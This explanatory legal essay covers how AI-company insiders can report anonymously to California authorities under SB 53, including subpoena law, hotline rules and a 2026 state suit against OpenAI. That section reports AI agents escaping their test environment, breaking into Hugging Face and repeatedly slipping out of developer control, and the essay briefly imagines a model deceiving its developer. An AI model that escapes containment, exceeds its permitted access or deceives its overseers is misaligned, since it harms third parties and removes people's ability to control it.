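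These rules apply only to breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and network security, and each country sets its own penalties. A California ban on hunting for reporters would also need an exception for stolen weights and other real security breaches. Barclays' 2016 policy shows one way to prevent misuse of such an exception. The bank could unmask a whistleblower only if its investigators found the allegations false and malicious, and compliance, not the person accused, decided whether to do so.

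## Can an anonymous tip start an investigation?

Yes, the Attorney General may investigate an AI company because of an unsigned letter, and could legally do so without any letter. But no law requires the Attorney General or Cal OES to investigate an insider's report, signed or unsigned. Their decision will probably depend on how much of the tip they can check, since they may be unable to ask the sender for more information.

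### The power to demand documents

As head of California's Department of Justice, the Attorney General can investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction under sections 11180 and following of the Government Code. The office can issue an *investigative subpoena*, a demand for documents or testimony, before it has sued or accused anyone. If a company refuses, the office has to ask a judge to enforce the demand.

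A judge deciding whether to enforce the Attorney General's subpoena will not require proof of a violation. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's subpoenas for business records and compared the power to issue them to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion. The court required only that the law authorize the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

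*Brovelli* drew on *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which salt producers objected to a federal order to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. The US Supreme Court held that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law even if its only motive is "official curiosity."

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could therefore send an unsigned letter about the deleted finding, and the Attorney General could subpoena the drafts of the summary the next day. The office would not have to show that the letter was reliable. It would usually not have to mention the letter, because the subpoena's validity does not depend on it.

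A detailed tip still makes the subpoena easier to enforce. If the letter identifies the summary and the week the finding disappeared, the office can ask for a few specific documents. If it says only that the company hides test results, the office may have to ask for every test result from the past year, and the company could object that the demand is too broad.

A search warrant is much harder to get from an anonymous tip. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb received an unsigned letter about a married couple who sold drugs. According to the letter, the wife would drive to Florida and leave the car for someone to load with drugs, and the husband would fly down and drive it back. The US Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone could not justify a search. It upheld the warrant because investigators had watched the husband fly to Florida and start driving north, as the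 letter predicted.

The difference exists because a warrant lets officers search at once, while a company can challenge a subpoena before it hands anything over. Warrants are also used to investigate crimes, and SB 53's penalties are civil, so the Attorney General would normally subpoena an AI company.

An inquiry is harder to justify when a tip describes a danger but no violation of law, because the law must authorize it. The office could say it is checking whether the company described the danger honestly in its safety framework and summaries, as SB 53 requires. Under *Brovelli*, the office may ask simply because it wants assurance that the company has obeyed the law. The company would have a stronger objection if the office already knew the company had fully disclosed the danger and only wanted to learn more about it.

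### What the Attorney General has to do with a tip

The statute, as published by Public.Law, requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for "possible investigation," so whoever receives the referral decides whether to investigate. The duty to refer covers anonymous calls too, because the statute does not require callers to give their names. When a caller alleges a violation of SB 53, the appropriate authority is normally the Attorney General's own office.

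The duty to refer, like the hotline's confidentiality rule, covers calls but not letters. An insider who wants some assurance that an official will at least pass on her report therefore has a reason to call.

The hotline has another small advantage over an unsigned letter. Under the same statute, a call or its referral cannot by itself start the legal deadline for suing. If a court measured the deadline from the day the state learned of a violation, a company could not argue that an anonymous hotline message alone had started it. No such express rule covers unsigned letters.

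An insider whose tip leads to no action has little recourse. California courts generally let the Attorney General decide which cases to pursue, and only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties.

### Cal OES can ignore reports from the public

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" critical safety incident reports that frontier developers submit through its portal but "may review" those from members of the public, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The act has no separate category for employees, so an insider who files on her own behalf is a member of the public, whether or not she signs the report.

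The reason for the distinction is that a developer knows what happened inside its own systems and breaks the law if it files a false report, whereas anyone with a grievance against a chatbot can use a public form. But under this rule, Cal OES must read the company's account of an incident and can leave an employee's account of it unread, even if the two conflict.

The act does not require reporters to identify themselves, but it does not stop Cal OES from asking for a name or email address on the form. Cal OES promises confidentiality on its web page but does not state there whether it accepts reports without a name. An insider would have to open the form to find out, preferably on her own device and away from her employer's network.

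The few details the form must ask for are a poor substitute for an interview. A date and a short description may be enough for an incident that caused a death, because officials can confirm it from other sources. They are less useful when a model has deceived its developer, since the only evidence may be in the company's logs. The act lets a developer amend its report if it learns more, but it has no matching provision for the public. An anonymous reporter who remembered a detail later would have to file a new report, and officials might not connect it to the first.

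Cal OES can also do less with a tip than the Attorney General. It cannot sue for penalties, and SB 53 does not give it subpoena power. It might claim that power under the Government Code, but the Code gives it to the head of a "department," and Cal OES is an office within the Governor's office. Its most useful response to a credible tip would be to forward the tip to the Attorney General, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

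| How the report arrives | May officials act on it if it is unsigned? | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the Attorney General's hotline | Yes | Refer it for review |
| Letter to the Attorney General | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Insider's report to Cal OES | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Developer's report to Cal OES | Does not arise, because the developer files as itself | Review it |

### What investigators lose without a name

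Suppose the evaluator's unsigned letter reads, "The company removed a serious test result from its last risk summary." A lawyer at the Attorney General's office would want to know which test it was, who removed the result, and whether the author saw the draft or heard about the removal from someone else. If the author gave no means of contact, the lawyer could not ask them.

The lawyer also can't confirm that the author works at the company. A rival, an activist or a former employee with a grudge could have sent the same tip. Language models have made this worse, because anyone can now produce a fluent letter full of plausible technical detail in minutes. If the letter is signed, the office can verify the signer's job.

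An anonymous author can't testify if the case reaches court. This matters more for a conversation that nobody wrote down than for the deleted finding, which the drafts should prove. Anonymity can also hurt the author if her employer works out who she is and punishes her, because she will have to prove that she wrote the letter before she can sue for retaliation.

In archived guidance, the California Public Utilities Commission told whistleblowers that its staff might not need to know who they were if they supplied documents. But if the information proved insufficient and a whistleblower had left no contact details, staff might "have difficulty proceeding." The commission also warned that it could not help people who did not provide enough information to support their claims.

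Federal workplace safety law favors signed complaints over unsigned ones. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employees who believe that a violation threatens physical harm can request an inspection in a signed, written notice, and the federal safety agency must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds. The agency also accepts unsigned complaints, but it often handles them by describing the alleged hazard to the employer and asking for a written response.

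That method is reasonable for a missing guardrail, because the employer can install one and send a photograph. It would be a bad way to handle the evaluator's letter, since the executive who removed the finding might be the one who answers it.

California's workplace safety agency also has to investigate complaints from employees and their representatives, normally within three working days if they allege a serious violation and 14 days otherwise. It may also investigate on its own initiative at any time. If an unsigned complaint doesn't show that an employee wrote it, the agency can still act but has more freedom not to. By contrast, SB 53 doesn't require either state office to investigate an AI insider's signed report, or even reply to it, though a signature makes the investigators' work easier.

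### How often anonymous reports turn out to be right

Most of the data come from companies' internal hotlines. The main source is NAVEX, which sells hotline software and publishes an annual benchmark from its customers' records. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, Keating (2026), a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, cites NAVEX's analysis of more than 2 million reports from over 4,000 organizations. Keating argues that anonymous reporting has risen or stayed high in recent years, reversing an earlier trend toward named reports, probably because employees fear retaliation.

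NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if the organization finds at least some merit in it. In its recent benchmarks, the typical organization substantiated roughly half of its named reports and somewhat more than a third of its anonymous ones. That gap is too small to justify ignoring anonymous reports.

Suppose an office investigates 100 named reports and substantiates 50, and investigates 100 anonymous reports and substantiates 35. If it had ignored the anonymous reports, it would have halved its caseload but missed 35 of the 85 substantiated reports, or about 41%. Those 35 would probably include some of the most serious reports, because people have the most reason to hide their names when they accuse someone powerful.

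The gap also doesn't show that people who withhold their names are less truthful. An organization may fail to substantiate an accurate report because it couldn't ask a follow-up question. Some people may stay anonymous because they have only a suspicion, and their reports would be harder to confirm even if they gave their names. The organizations are also judging complaints against themselves, and may find it easier to dismiss one when nobody will ask about it later.

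These figures are a weak guide to what will happen in California, because corporate hotlines mostly receive complaints about things like bullying, favoritism and expenses. A report that a company misled the state about a dangerous model is rarer and more technical, and the company's own records may show whether it is true. Neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES has published figures on how many of the AI reports they receive are anonymous or how many prove correct.

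### Staying anonymous while answering questions

An insider can avoid most of these drawbacks if investigators can reach her without learning her name. The most established method is to report through a lawyer. The evaluator's lawyer could write to the Attorney General on behalf of "a client who saw the draft," confirm that the client works at the company, and relay questions and answers.

A person who wants to claim a reward from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without giving her name must have a lawyer, and must identify herself before the agency pays. The agency can call the lawyer, who has a professional duty not to knowingly make false statements.

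The state might still try to learn the client's name from the lawyer. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a lawyer sent the federal tax agency a check on behalf of unnamed clients, and the agency demanded their names. The Ninth Circuit applied California law and held that he did not have to reveal them. Courts have since treated the case as an exception, because a client's identity is not normally privileged. An insider should ask her lawyer about this risk before the lawyer contacts anyone.

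Lawyers are also expensive, and SB 53 offers no reward that an insider could use to pay one. Some nonprofits, such as Whistleblower Aid, represent insiders for free, but they can't take every case.

Even without a lawyer, the evaluator can make her letter easy to check. She could give the title of the summary, the date of the draft, the name of the test and the system that stores the logs. Investigators could then subpoena the documents from the company, which would be better evidence than copies from an unknown sender. She would also avoid sending a copy that the company may have marked to identify her. But precise details shorten the list of people who could have written the letter.

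The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to an insider who needs to send confidential material. It bars liability under federal and state trade secret law for someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Disclosures to officials may be made "directly or indirectly," which suits a report through a go-between. The act would not clearly cover a report of a danger that breaks no law.

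She could also put a made-up phrase in the letter and keep a record of it. If she repeated the phrase in a later letter, the office would have good reason to think both came from the same person. The phrase could also later help her prove to a court that she was the author. But the phrase would not let officials ask her questions, so she would have to guess what they needed to know.

A *two-way anonymous inbox* solves that problem. The reporter submits her tip through a website and receives login details for a private mailbox. Officials leave questions there and she returns to answer them when it is safe, so neither side needs the other's name or address.

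The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an inbox of this kind in November 2025. People professionally connected to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous, follow the progress of their report and answer further questions through an encrypted channel. The EU's legal protection against retaliation did not cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026.

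The EU Whistleblower Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, so an anonymous report may go unanswered. Where the directive's duties apply, authorities must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for either California office.

An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office if her employer offers its models in Europe, but California law might not protect her if she does. Section 1107.1 does not list foreign authorities. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency," and it is unclear whether a California court would count the European Commission as one.

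The Attorney General could open a similar inbox without new legislation, since nothing in SB 53 limits how the office receives reports. The software already exists, and the number of genuine reports should be small because the law covers only a handful of companies. Staff would still have to sort them from deliberate fakes and complaints about chatbots. The inbox would help staff spot the fakes, because someone who invented a story would have to keep answering detailed questions about it.

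### The suit against OpenAI

The first large test of the state's investigative powers against an AI company began with a public event. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Attorney General started an investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At the end of September, the office announced that it had demanded information from the company (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

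On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

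The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It does not list SB 53, which is consistent with state officials' view that the break-in fell below that law's reporting threshold. The cover alone does not rule out an argument based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law can incorporate violations of other statutes.

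The remedies depend on which laws the state uses. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which equals the penalty for 400 violations at that rate, although a court might count many violations if OpenAI misled many people.

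The suit could matter to insiders who want to report a danger that breaks no AI-specific rule. If the court accepts that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General will have a firmer basis for investigating such dangers, and insiders will find it easier to argue that they are reporting a violation of law, as section 1102.5 requires. The court had not ruled on the state's claims as of early December 2026.

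The complaint also shows how little a subpoena may produce at first. The state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's account, the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, calls this an accusation of obstruction. But OpenAI told reporters that it had engaged "constructively" with the office and would continue to, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

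Even so, the complaint states that during the inquiry OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state did not need an insider to supply that number.

Nothing made public so far shows that an insider helped start the case. The complaint's opening paragraphs rely on the attack, OpenAI's statements and admissions, and incidents that OpenAI and third parties identified. They also quote "current and former employees" who warned of a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, but give no source for the warning, which could as easily have come from a public letter as from a private report. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, without attributing this to a whistleblower. It makes its allegations on "information and belief," a standard phrase that lets a plaintiff sue before it has all the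 proof.

The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. If an employee had noticed those signs and sent an unsigned letter in June, the Attorney General could have started investigating then by issuing a subpoena. If the letter had identified the relevant logs and dates, the company would also have had difficulty answering it with blog posts.

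Signing a report does not guarantee action either. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that the company denied it. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over the accusation. The group gave its name, but as an outsider it could not tell investigators which internal documents to ask for.
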